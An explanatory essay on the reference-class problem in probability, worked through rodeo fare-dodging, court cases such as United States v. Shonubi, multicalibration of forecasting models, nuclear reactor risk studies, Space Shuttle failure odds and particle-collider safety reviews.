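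But the right figure may lie outside that range. Scouts and Canadians both paid far more often than the rest of the crowd, so each fact about Alfred is evidence that he paid, and the two together may be stronger evidence than either alone. Suppose that being a scout and being Canadian are unrelated, both among those who paid and among those who did not. The expected number of paying Canadian scouts is then 20 × 9/20 × 2/20, or 0.9, and the expected number of non-paying ones is 980 × 1/980 × 1/980, or about 0.001. The probability that Alfred did not pay is then about 0.1%. The counts don't show whether the assumption holds, and it could easily be wrong. If the scoutmaster bought tickets for the local troop and Alfred came on his own, he may well be the one scout who did not pay.

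The preference for narrower classes also needs limits. The class containing only Alfred is the narrowest, but its frequency is 0 or 1 and nobody knows which. Henry Kyburg, an American philosopher, treated such a frequency as an interval from 0 to 1, which is too vague to override a precise figure from a wider class. Artificial classes are harder to exclude. One example is the class made up of Alfred and whichever scout failed to pay. It has one or two members, and at least half of them did not pay. Because this class is narrower than the class of scouts, a strict reading of Reichenbach's rule would replace 0.10 with a figure of at least 0.5. Everyone agrees that such a class is irrelevant, but according to Thorn, earlier theories mostly put off explaining why.

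Salmon proposed using the broadest homogeneous class, one that cannot be divided in any way that changes the frequency. The whole crowd is not homogeneous, because the scouts in it paid much more often than the others. The scouts are not homogeneous either, because the nine who paid can be separated from the one who did not. The same division is possible in any finite group, so the only homogeneous classes are those in which everyone paid or nobody did. Salmon avoided this result by defining his classes as endless sequences of events in time, but that definition does not fit a rodeo crowd. Roth and Tolbert add that no finite amount of data could confirm that a class is homogeneous, because the test covers every possible way of dividing it.

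Thorn's *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes* gives the best defence of narrower classes. He considers policies that give the same credence to any two people whom the forecaster cannot tell apart. He measures the policies' accuracy with proper scoring rules, under which forecasters expect the best score by reporting their real credences. He proves that, under any such rule, none of these policies gets a better total score than one that uses the frequency in the most specific class the forecaster can distinguish.

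Squared error is one such rule, and lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives each of the ten scouts a 0.10 probability of not having paid, the total error is 9 × 0.01 + 0.81, or 0.90. With the crowd's figure of 0.98, it is about 8.64. The 0.10 forecast scores better over the ten scouts together, but if Alfred is the scout who did not pay, the crowd's figure was much the better forecast for him.

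The theorem also requires a known frequency for the most specific class, which Alfred's case lacks. Thorn estimates a missing frequency by treating the narrow class as one of many possible subgroups of a wider class. Canadian scouts are a one-person subgroup of the ten scouts, and one in ten such subgroups consists of a non-payer, which gives 0.10. They are also a one-person subgroup of the three Canadians, which gives 0.33. The method therefore leads to the same conflict it was supposed to resolve.

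### Why courts hesitate

Judges resisted such numbers long before Cohen. Cohen quotes a Massachusetts judge who wrote in 1940 that a court could not find that an undescribed car was coloured merely because coloured cars outnumbered black ones that year. The judge wanted evidence that produces actual belief, but that requirement doesn't explain why a count would not produce belief, especially when the majority is large.

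Bolinger, in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, compares two kinds of evidence. Suppose a bus injures someone in a town where the Blue Bus Company owns 90% of the buses. It seems wrong to hold the company liable on its market share alone. Now suppose two companies have equal fleets, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says the bus was blue. Holding the company liable seems acceptable here, although the finding is less likely to be correct. The size of the probability therefore cannot fully explain why the cases seem different.

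Bolinger reports an explanation from David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher that evidence should be sensitive to the truth. If the bus had been green, the witness would probably have said so, but Blue would still have owned 90% of the buses. Her own account also considers how much harm a mistake would do. A court that finds someone liable stops taking seriously the possibility that the person is innocent. To do that, it needs either evidence strong enough to dismiss the possibility or a probability of error so low that, given the harm a mistake would do, it doesn't affect what the court should do. She also considers who suffers from the mistakes. A court that relied on market share would make Blue pay for every accident that lacked better evidence, including those that green buses caused, while a witness's mistakes would not all harm the same company.

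Judges had to decide such a question in the case of Charles Shonubi, a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge. In December 1991, customs officers in New York detained him after a flight from Nigeria, and he passed 103 balloons containing 427.4 grams of heroin. A jury convicted him. Under federal sentencing guidelines, drugs from related trips counted toward his sentence as much as the drugs he was convicted of importing. Judge Jack Weinstein found that Shonubi had made eight smuggling trips, multiplied 427.4 grams by eight, and sentenced him to 151 months in prison. The guideline range for the last load alone would have been 78 to 97 months.

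The appeal court overturned the sentence. Writing for the court in *United States v. Shonubi*, Cardamone (1993) accepted that Shonubi had probably carried heroin on all eight trips, but found no proof of how much he had carried on the first seven. To count those amounts, a court needed "specific evidence", such as drug records, admissions or live testimony.

Weinstein then collected data on a larger class, 117 other Nigerian heroin swallowers arrested at the same airport in the same period. Their average load was 432.1 grams. A government expert used a computer to add up seven of these loads picked at random, 100,000 times over. He concluded that there was a 75% probability that Shonubi had carried more than 2,712.6 grams on the seven trips. Weinstein settled on a total of between 1,000 and 3,000 grams and, after an increase for perjury, again sentenced him to 151 months. The appeal court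 overturned this sentence too. Newman (1997) wrote in *United States v. Shonubi* that the records of what 117 other people had done were not specific evidence of what Shonubi had done. A later opinion in *United States v. Shonubi* gives 97 months as the bottom of the new sentencing range.

The two classes give similar totals here. Seven loads the size of Shonubi's own last one come to 2,992 grams, and seven average loads from the other couriers come to 3,025. One difficulty is that both figures come only from trips that ended in arrest, so they are too high if heavier loads are more likely to lead to arrest. They are also too high if couriers learn to swallow more with practice. An expert whom Weinstein appointed concluded that they do, after spooning a pound of powdered sugar into 103 balloons and thinking about swallowing them. The computer simulation also treated the seven trips as independent,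 although one man's loads probably resemble each other more than those of seven strangers.

Defenders of statistical proof have a good reply to the demand for specific evidence, which is that most such evidence also relies on inference from other cases. Weinstein pointed out that the 427.4 grams was itself an estimate, because a chemist had weighed the heroin in only four of the 103 balloons and multiplied the average. Newman answered that Shonubi had not objected to this, and that these were at least his own balloons. But a witness is rated "80% reliable" on the basis of other identifications, often by other people. Bolinger names Frederick Schauer, Dale Nance and Federico Picinali among those who think that a group is often the relevant class for judging one of its members.

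Their position is strongest against the number the appeal court used instead. The court accepted that Shonubi smuggled heroin on all eight trips but in effect counted zero grams for seven of them, which is clearly a worse estimate than almost any the statistics suggest. To pass the 1,000-gram threshold that Weinstein applied, Shonubi would have needed to carry only about 82 grams on each earlier trip, less than a fifth of his last load.

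The court, however, meant the rule as a safeguard, not as a way to make the best estimate. Newman argued that it was needed because the guidelines punished conduct no jury had considered as heavily as conduct that had led to a conviction. He left open whether statistics might help once there was some specific evidence of quantity. The court accepted a large error in Shonubi's favour to avoid the risk of a smaller one against him. Better statistics would not remove the need to judge which error is worse.

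### Dawid on individual risk

It is unclear whether Alfred has a probability of his own that the class frequencies approximate. In *On Individual Risk* (2014), the Cambridge statistician Dawid examines two ways to define one. The first starts with groups and works towards the individual, as the rules for choosing a class do. Dawid concludes that this approach cannot be made entirely satisfactory.

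The alternative is to start with a probability for each individual and work out what follows for groups. If the individual probabilities are right, they should match the frequencies in every group a forecaster can pick out. This requirement appears to give each person an essentially unique risk, but only relative to an information base, meaning the facts the forecaster may use about each person. Alfred would have one risk relative to records of nationality and scouting, and perhaps another if the records also showed which gate he used. Dawid adds that these values are typically impossible to compute. He regards individual risk as "highly problematic" in philosophy but still useful in practice to people who know its limits.

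### Two models that fit the same classes

Roth and Tolbert take up the second approach with finite data, and ask what happens when a statistical model makes predictions for a great many people. Suppose an organiser uses a model to predict, from recorded facts about each spectator, the probability that the person did not pay. The model is consistent with a class S if it is calibrated on S to within a tolerance ε:

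|average prediction in S − share of S who did not pay| ≤ ε.

A model is multicalibrated for a collection of classes if it is consistent with every class in the collection, even where the classes overlap. In 2018, Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that such a model always exists and that finding one takes a manageable amount of data. They look for a class on which the model fails, adjust its predictions there and repeat. Each adjustment lowers the model's average squared error, which cannot fall below zero, so the adjustments eventually stop.

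This removes the need to choose between the scouts and the Canadians, because one model can fit both. However, models that do so can still give different probabilities. Suppose a season of rodeos has 4,000 spectators, with 1,000 in each of four groups. The table gives each model's predicted probability of non-payment, followed by the share who did not pay.

| Group | Model 1 | Model 2 | Did not pay |
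|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian scouts | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Other scouts | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Other Canadians | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Everyone else | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Both models predict an average of 0.20 for scouts, 0.40 for Canadians and 0.40 for the whole crowd, and all three figures are exactly right. Someone who checks only those classes therefore can't tell which model is better, even though the two models' predictions differ by 0.20 for every spectator.

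Roth and Tolbert answer this by treating the disagreement itself as a class. Let ε be 0.10. Model 1 gives the lower prediction for Canadian scouts and for everyone else. These 2,000 people form a class, on which Model 1 predicts an average of 0.30 and Model 2 an average of 0.50. The averages are 0.20 apart, so at least one model must be off by 0.10 or more. The organiser counts 900 people who did not pay, a share of 0.45, so Model 1 is off by 0.15 and Model 2 by 0.05.

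The organiser therefore raises Model 1's predictions by 0.15 throughout this class, to 0.25 and 0.65. For the other 2,000 people, Model 1 predicts an average of 0.50 and the true share is 0.35, so the organiser lowers its predictions by 0.15, to 0.15 and 0.55. Model 1's average squared error falls from 0.220 to about 0.198, and the two models now differ by only 0.05 on each person. The corrected Model 1 is right for all four groups because the example uses convenient numbers, and in practice that would be lucky. The improvement in total accuracy doesn't depend on luck, because it follows from correcting the average on a class where the model was wrong.

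With only two recorded facts per person, the organiser could have counted the Canadian scouts. With hundreds of facts, there are too many combinations to count, but the disagreement between the models shows which people to look at. The general argument follows the same steps. Suppose two models differ by more than ε on at least a share ε of the population. If we divide those people by which model predicts higher, at least one group contains a share of ε/2 or more of the population, and the models' average predictions for that group differ by more than ε. Whatever the group's true frequency is, at least one model's average misses it by more than ε/2. Correcting that model lowers its squared error by an amount that depends on ε, so the number of corrections has an upper limit.

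This procedure, Reconcile, comes from *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022). In Roth and Tolbert's example, two fairly accurate models must agree to within 0.05 on 95% of people, with 95% confidence. Ignoring constant factors, this takes about 800 rounds and 34,000 observed outcomes. The number of outcomes needed does not grow with the amount of information recorded about each person. But the outcomes must be a random sample of the population the models make predictions about, so data from last year's crowds would be less useful if this year's rodeo had a higher fence.

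### What remains for one person

If the guarantee requires the models to agree on 95% of a crowd of 1,000, they may still disagree by any amount on the other 50 people, and Alfred may be one of them. Even if the models agreed perfectly, his figure would still depend on what the records include. Roth and Tolbert accept that the problem remains for any one person, and claim only that, with enough data, it cannot affect a large share of the predictions when many are made.

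Alfred is the only Canadian scout at the original rodeo. If one model gives him a probability of 0.10 and another gives him 0.33, and they agree about everyone else, the region of disagreement contains only Alfred. Correcting one of the models would require finding out whether he paid, which the court does not know. The directors deciding whether to release an AI model are in the same position when two advisers disagree about it, because the only outcome that bears on the dispute will come after they have decided.

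## Nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle: a probability built from parts

In the early 1970s, US officials asked engineers how likely the core of a nuclear reactor was to melt. Unlike the rodeo's organisers, who could count how many people had paid, the engineers had no accidents to count, because no commercial reactor of the usual American type had melted. So they divided the accident into steps, found a failure rate for each step, and calculated a probability from those rates.

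### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what could happen next, depending on whether each safety system works or fails. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one system to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. Engineers use fault trees to find the probabilities at the branches of an event tree.

This example uses a simplified reactor and invented figures. The reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so pumps must keep cooling it. A storm cuts the plant off from the electricity grid once in ten years. Two diesel generators then start, and either one can power the pumps. If both fail, a pump driven by the reactor's own steam takes over. Each generator fails once in 100 attempts, and the steam pump fails once in 20.

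If the generators fail independently, both fail once in 10,000 attempts. Multiplying along the path to a melted core gives

0.1 × 1/10,000 × 1/20 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year,

or once in 2 million years. Each number comes from a different reference class: power cuts in the region, attempts to start similar generators, and tests of similar pumps. All three classes are large enough to count, although the accident itself has never happened.

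But the general rule for three events is

P(A ∧ B ∧ C) = P(A) · P(B | A) · P(C | A ∧ B).

The engineers therefore need to know how often the generators fail in a storm that has cut off the grid, and how often the steam pump fails when both generators have failed. Test records mostly show how often each machine fails on an ordinary day, and those rates equal the ones the engineers need only if the failures are independent.

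Suppose that one in ten generator failures comes from dirty fuel in a shared tank, which stops both generators. The two generators then fail together about 1.1 times in 1,000 attempts. Suppose also that one in 1,000 of the storms floods the basement that houses all three machines. The flood alone adds 0.1 × 1/1,000, or 10⁻⁴ per year.

| Assumption | Core melts per year | Average time between melts |
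|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.0000005 | 2 million years |
| Shared fuel tank | 0.0000054 | 185,000 years |
| Shared fuel tank and basement | 0.000105 | 9,500 years |

The shared causes make a melt about 200 times more likely but hardly change the failure rate of any single machine, so testing the machines separately would give nearly the same results in all three cases.

### The Reactor Safety Study

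In 1957, the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated American reactors, asked experts about the probability of a catastrophic accident. They estimated about one in a million per reactor per year. But the commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. In 1972, it started a study under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to calculate the probability. The study took three years and cost about $4 million.

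In October 1975, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400. The study put the probability of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year for the 100 reactors that the NRC expected to be running by about 1980. According to the study, most melts would kill nobody outside the plant. The probability that one of the 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people was one in a million per year, about the same as the probability that a meteorite would kill that many.

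Rasmussen's team analysed only two reactors in detail and applied the results to all 100. One of the two had an automatic pump switch that made a core melt ten times less likely in one kind of accident, but many of the other reactors lacked this switch. The team did warn against multiplying the figure by 1,000 to predict the risk from 1,000 reactors in the year 2000, because newer reactors would probably be safer.

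### The Lewis review

After Congressman Morris Udall expressed misgivings about the study, the NRC asked seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found the method sound but could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. They were certain, however, that the study's stated uncertainty, a factor of five in either direction, was too small.

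One of their examples was the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which shut the reactor down, would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 times. If the rods fail independently, the probability that all three fail is 10⁻¹². If all of them fail on 1% of the occasions when one does, it is 10⁻⁶. Rasmussen's team took the geometric mean of these two figures:

√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹.

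The ordinary average is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times higher. The reviewers saw no good reason for the team's choice and wrote that its arbitrariness "boggles the mind". They preferred to give a range when the evidence could not support a single number.

A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 had already shown how much a shared cause can matter. It burned through cables and disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. After five and a half hours, the last four of the eleven relief valves failed, and the only pump still supplying water was one designed for another purpose. Workers repaired the valves in time.

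Rasmussen's team calculated that such a fire had a 1 in 300 chance of melting the core. It treated the failure time of the last four valves as random, with an average of five and a half hours, which gave a 63% probability that they would fail within that time. They actually failed because their shared supply of compressed air ran out. Lewis and colleagues compared the valves to a car that has gone 250 miles on a full tank. By the team's formula, the car would have about a 14% chance of going 500 miles on its next tank.

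The study also erred in the other direction by giving little credit to people's ability to improvise, which had saved Browns Ferry. No one could prove that it had included every important accident, and some reviewers had a "nagging uncertainty" that something new would turn up. One of them, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that the risk was far below the limit set by experience. When the interviewer on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television programme *Nuclear Reactors* asked Lewis whether the findings might be right with no way to measure whether they were, he replied, "That's exactly right."

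On 18 January 1979, the NRC's chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement that the commission no longer endorsed the study's executive summary and did not regard the study's figure for overall risk as reliable. The commission still wanted its staff to use the method more widely. Staff could use the study's numbers to compare designs, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision.

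### Three Mile Island and the later record

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, the operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Little radioactivity escaped from the building. Rasmussen's team had named small leaks and human error among the main sources of risk. The study's ranking of dangers was therefore useful, but the Lewis review had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect it.

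The accident was weaker evidence about the overall figure. Suppose American reactors had run for a total of 500 years by then. The probability of one melt in that time would be about 2.4% at a rate of 1 in 20,000 a year and about 30% at 1 in 1,000, so the accident favours the higher rate by about 12 to 1. But it favours 1 in 4,000, the top of the study's own range, over 1 in 20,000 by less than 5 to 1.

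Reviewers in the industry thought that the study had overestimated the risk. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a report that drew on work for the electricity industry's research institute, concluded that the average figure was most likely 12 times too high and that the error range was 13 times too narrow. Even after Three Mile Island, *WASH-1400* (1981), an article with the same name as the study, argued that the core-melt figure could not be an underestimate. It compared the prediction with three sets of reactors: American commercial reactors, commercial reactors worldwide, and the worldwide set plus the US Navy's. The Navy's reactors add many years of operation without a melt, but Lewis and colleagues had doubted that the Navy's record applied to commercial plants.

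American commercial reactors have now run for more than 4,000 years in total with one core melt, a rate at the top of the study's range. The worldwide record is harder to interpret because three cores melted at Fukushima in 2011 after a tsunami flooded backup generators. Reactors cooled by ordinary water, the type the study covered, have run for roughly 15,000 years in total. At the study's rate of 1 melt in 20,000 years, the expected number of melts is 0.75. If Fukushima counts as three independent melts, the total is four, and the probability of four or more is less than 1%. If it counts as one accident, the total is two, and the probability of two or more is about 17%. Neither total includes Chernobyl, because its reactor had a different design.

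### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle had a clearer record because each flight either brought its crew home or did not. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the January 1986 loss of the Shuttle Challenger. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the probability of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers at NASA, the US space agency. He pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

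Part of the disagreement was about the reference class. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs. He thought special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each Shuttle used two such rockets, which doubled the risk. NASA officials replied that the earlier rockets had no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0."

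The officials had a point, because NASA took more care with crewed flights. But the narrower class contained too few flights to support their number. Before the Challenger accident, the Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. If the risk were 1 in 100 per flight, the probability of 24 safe flights in a row would still be 79%.

The estimates for the main engines varied just as widely. The engines had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half. Many of the problems seemed to be solved, but Feynman guessed there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. At 500 seconds per mission, that is a 1 in 500 chance of a surprise for each engine on each flight. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre put the total risk at 1 in 300, engineers at the manufacturer at 1 in 10,000, and NASA's managers at 1 in 100,000.

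Feynman especially criticized officials for treating past success as evidence of safety. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded some of the rubber seals in the booster rockets. In one case it had eaten through a third of a seal's radius, and officials said this left "a safety factor of three". Feynman replied that the designers had not meant the seals to wear, so any wear was a warning that nobody fully understood them. He compared a safe flight after such a warning to surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

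The Shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011, and NASA lost two crews, one on Challenger and one on Columbia in 2003. If the risk per flight were a constant 1 in 100, the probability of exactly two losses in 135 flights would be about 24%. If the risk were 1 in 100,000, the probability would be about 1 in 1.1 million. The record is therefore roughly 260,000 times more likely under the engineers' figure of 1 in 100.

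This result can test the figure for the whole programme but not for any one launch. NASA's analysts later reassessed the programme using a risk model that included the lessons of both accidents. They put the risk at roughly 1 in 10 on the early flights and about 1 in 90 on the last ones. At 1 in 10, the probability of at most one loss in the first 25 flights is 27%, so the actual record of one loss fits that estimate too. An average of 1 in 67 over the programme can therefore hide very different risks from flight to flight.

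It also leaves out what people knew on the day. Before Challenger's last flight, engineers at the booster's manufacturer argued against launching because the cold might stop the seals from working. For someone with that information, neither 1 in 67 nor 1 in 100 was the right probability for that launch.

### Degrees of belief

George Apostolakis, a nuclear engineer who later became an NRC commissioner, argued in a 1990 article in *Science* that such probabilities should be treated as degrees of belief. He favored this Bayesian framework because safety assessments have to combine expert opinion with test results and operating records. On this view, 1 in 20,000 is a measure of how strongly an informed person should expect a melt, not a physical property of the reactor that someone could measure.

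Lewis and colleagues had also defended the use of expert opinion, pointing out that the betting odds on racehorses agree remarkably well with the results over many races. But bettors see thousands of races and learn from their mistakes. An engineer may have similar experience with sticking valves, but nobody has it with core melts. The reviewers noted that Rasmussen's team had used expert opinion only for individual steps, never for the overall figure. They were most worried about steps with which nobody had any experience, such as the steel vessel around the core bursting.

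If the numbers are degrees of belief, they are usually more reliable for ranking dangers than for measuring the total risk. Suppose engineers calculate that one sequence of failures is ten times as likely as another, and both require the same pump to fail. If the pump fails five times as often as estimated, both probabilities rise fivefold and the ranking stays the same. Rasmussen's team found that a problem with a check valve contributed most to the risk of a melt in one of the two reactors it studied, and the industry dealt with the problem wherever it applied. This was clearly worthwhile whether the total was 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 2,000. Ranking is less reliable when an error affects only one of the sequences, as a missed shared cause often does, and it cannot include an accident that nobody has thought of.

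### The nuclear safety goals

In 1986, the NRC nevertheless adopted safety goals that use absolute numbers. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. A similar goal covers cancer. The 1975 study put an American's yearly risk of dying in an accident at 1 in 1,600, which makes the limit for prompt deaths 1 in 1.6 million per year. The NRC later adopted a simpler target of less than one damaged core in 10,000 reactor-years.

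Nobody can observe whether a plant meets a limit of 1 in 1.6 million per year, so the NRC must rely on a calculation. The NRC also uses calculated risk when an owner asks to change a plant's licence. Under its 1998 guidance, the owner has a good case if the change raises the calculated frequency of core damage by less than one in a million per year, but must also show that the plant keeps enough safety margin and several layers of protection.

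Critics object that this treats degrees of belief as measurements. In a 1990 study of five plants, the NRC itself warned readers to be cautious about any core damage frequency below 1 in 100,000 per year, because the analysis might leave out important events. The threshold for licence changes is ten times smaller. Defenders can reply that the threshold applies to the difference between two calculations for the same plant, so most omissions cancel. But an omission cancels only if the licence change doesn't affect the omitted risk. Suppose an owner wants to keep a backup generator out of service for longer. If the model leaves out floods, it also leaves out the extra danger of having one fewer generator during a flood.

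The NRC partly addresses this by basing its decisions on engineering judgement as well as calculated probabilities, an approach it calls "risk-informed". It also has three kinds of evidence that help correct the calculations.

The best evidence is about parts, because pumps, valves and generators fail often enough for engineers to count the failures and correct the rates. Sometimes they can check a whole safety system in the same way. By 1978, the record for emergency shutdown systems of American design covered 659 reactor-years and included one system that a test in Germany had found out of order. NRC staff used this record to estimate that such systems fail about 6 of every 100,000 times they are needed, four to five times as often as Rasmussen's team had calculated.

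Near-accidents, or precursors, provide more evidence. For each one, analysts estimate the probability that the core would have melted, given what had already failed. They then add up these probabilities and divide by the number of reactor-years of operation. The estimate for the Browns Ferry fire was 1 in 300. Dividing that by the roughly 200 reactor-years before the 1975 study appeared gives 1 in 60,000 per reactor-year, so this one fire adds a third of the study's total. The study had treated fires as a negligible source of risk. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes an NRC review that found 169 precursors between 1969 and 1979, with Three Mile Island the most serious and Browns Ferry second. Precursors let analysts learn from many events without waiting for a melt, but the probabilities still come from a model, and the 1 in 300 estimate relied on the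 mistaken treatment of the valves.

The third source is a fleet of similar plants. When a shared cause of failure turns up at one plant, the NRC can make the others look for it. In 2000, an NRC advisory committee pointed to a significant fall in failures from shared causes when it replied to the Union of Concerned Scientists in *Union of Concerned Scientists Report, "Nuclear Plant Risk Studies"*. The group had complained that the NRC required owners to calculate accident probabilities without setting minimum standards for the calculations, and that the results were too optimistic. A company with a new AI model can draw the same kind of tree, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposes. But the company has far fewer failures to count and no fleet of similar models with a long record.

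Even a large fleet's record is little help in checking the risk figure for one plant. If the owner estimates a plant's risk of a core melt at 1 in 10,000 per year but the true risk is 1 in 1,000, the plant will still most likely run for 40 years without one.

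## Particle colliders: when the safety argument itself may be wrong

Reactor engineers could count broken pumps even when no core had melted, but physicists assessing whether a particle collider might destroy the Earth had no comparable failures to count, because any danger would come from physics that nobody had yet observed. They did have a very large number of natural collisions that resembled the planned ones.

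Two colliders raised the question. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, began colliding gold nuclei in 2000. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European laboratory CERN built near Geneva, first circulated beams in 2008 and mostly collides protons. Each laboratory could avoid any risk by leaving its machine off and giving up the experiments.

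Critics worried about three possible disasters. A collision might create a tiny black hole that would absorb the Earth. It might change empty space to a state of lower energy, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Or it might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that contains many strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. A stable strangelet with a negative charge would attract nuclei, absorb them and grow, perhaps until it had converted the whole Earth.

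### Cosmic rays as a reference class

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space that have struck the Moon, the Earth and the stars for billions of years, and the most energetic have far more energy than any particle a collider can produce. If N natural collisions of some kind have caused no catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe in each one is unlikely to be much more than 1/N. A machine that makes n collisions of the same kind then has a risk of at most about n/N.

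*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, revised a report that Brookhaven's director had commissioned. It updated a 1983 calculation by the astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees on whether collisions could cause empty space to decay. About 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energy or above have occurred close enough for their effects to have reached us, and no such decay has been seen. RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the upper limit on the probability that it would cause the decay in that time is 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

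Strangelets are harder to rule out this way, because the products of natural collisions usually move much faster than those made in a collider. In a collider, two nuclei with equal energy meet head-on, so whatever they produce may be almost at rest. When a cosmic ray hits a nucleus on the Moon, the products keep moving at close to the speed of light. A fast strangelet would probably break up against other nuclei before it could stop and grow. To allow for this, Jaffe and colleagues counted each lunar collision as a millionth of a RHIC collision.

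They also had to decide which lunar collisions were similar enough to count. The table shows four choices. In it, "gold" includes other very heavy nuclei, and "lower energy" means the energy of an earlier Brookhaven accelerator.

| Collisions counted | Number on the Moon in 5 billion years | After the discount for speed | Upper limit on RHIC's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron and iron, lower energy | 10²⁸ | 10²² | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
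| Iron and iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold and iron, lower energy | 10²³ | 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Gold and iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹¹ | 1 |

A limit of 1 rules nothing out. As with John Smith's lifespan, a closer match leaves fewer cases, and here the closest match leaves too few to be useful. Jaffe and colleagues preferred the limit of 2 × 10⁻¹¹, a choice that the counts alone cannot justify. They relied on theory, which suggests that strangelets form more easily at lower energies and that iron is heavy enough to stand in for gold.

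In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) looked for natural collisions that matched RHIC's in speed. They assumed the worst case, in which every strangelet starts at rest relative to the colliding pair, and those made by cosmic rays hitting the Moon would not survive. Cosmic rays also occasionally hit each other in space, and a few meet nearly head-on with nearly equal energies. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift in the gas between the stars until a new star formed from it, then consume the star in something like a supernova. Astronomers see at most about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, and would have noticed if strangelets had raised that rate by half. This put the probability of producing a dangerous strangelet below 10⁻¹⁹ per collision, or below 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years at RHIC.

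If the risk were at the limit given by Dar and colleagues, running RHIC for 500 million years would produce an average of one dangerous strangelet, and the probability of at least one would be about 63%. Their conclusion that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years" therefore doesn't follow.

Their limit also depends on how long a strangelet lasts. One that decayed within a few thousand years would vanish in space before a star could form, but would have enough time to stop and grow on Earth. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent collected such loopholes and added that a strangelet might become harmless by absorbing hydrogen in space but keep growing among the heavier nuclei on Earth. He concluded that data alone cannot establish any limit, because every limit also needs theoretical assumptions. Nobody can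 claim a risk below one in a billion unless the chance that those assumptions are wrong is about that small.

Jaffe and colleagues conceded that there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit," but replied that the loopholes require contrived assumptions and do not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely. They were confident mainly because of theory. Strangelets would be cold and fragile, while the collisions are extremely hot, so producing one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. One deliberately generous estimate is that a small, negatively charged strangelet would appear once in 10⁴⁶ collisions.

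### The 2008 review of the LHC

CERN commissioned its own review from five physicists, four of whom worked in its theory division. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic rays had already caused about 100,000 times as many collisions on Earth, at the LHC's energy or above, as the complete LHC programme would. For the Sun, the figure was about a billion times as many.

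The difference in speed also matters for black holes, so the safety argument about them had several steps. On the usual theory, a microscopic black hole would evaporate almost at once through the radiation that Stephen Hawking predicted, though nobody has observed this radiation directly. If the theory is wrong and such black holes are stable, most should carry an electric charge. Charged black holes produced by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, and both have survived.

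Stable, uncharged black holes are the difficult case, because fast ones could pass through the Earth while slow ones from the LHC might stay. But white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even the fast ones. If these black holes could grow quickly, they would have destroyed such stars long before the stars reached the ages astronomers observe. In theories where the black holes grow slowly, the Earth would survive for billions of years. Ellis and colleagues concluded that microscopic black holes present "no conceivable danger."

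They gave no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that physicists had not published any odds for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the five, gave a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. It objects that the chance of such a small figure being wrong is much greater than the figure itself.

### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

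Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this objection into a formula. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | ¬A) · P(¬A).

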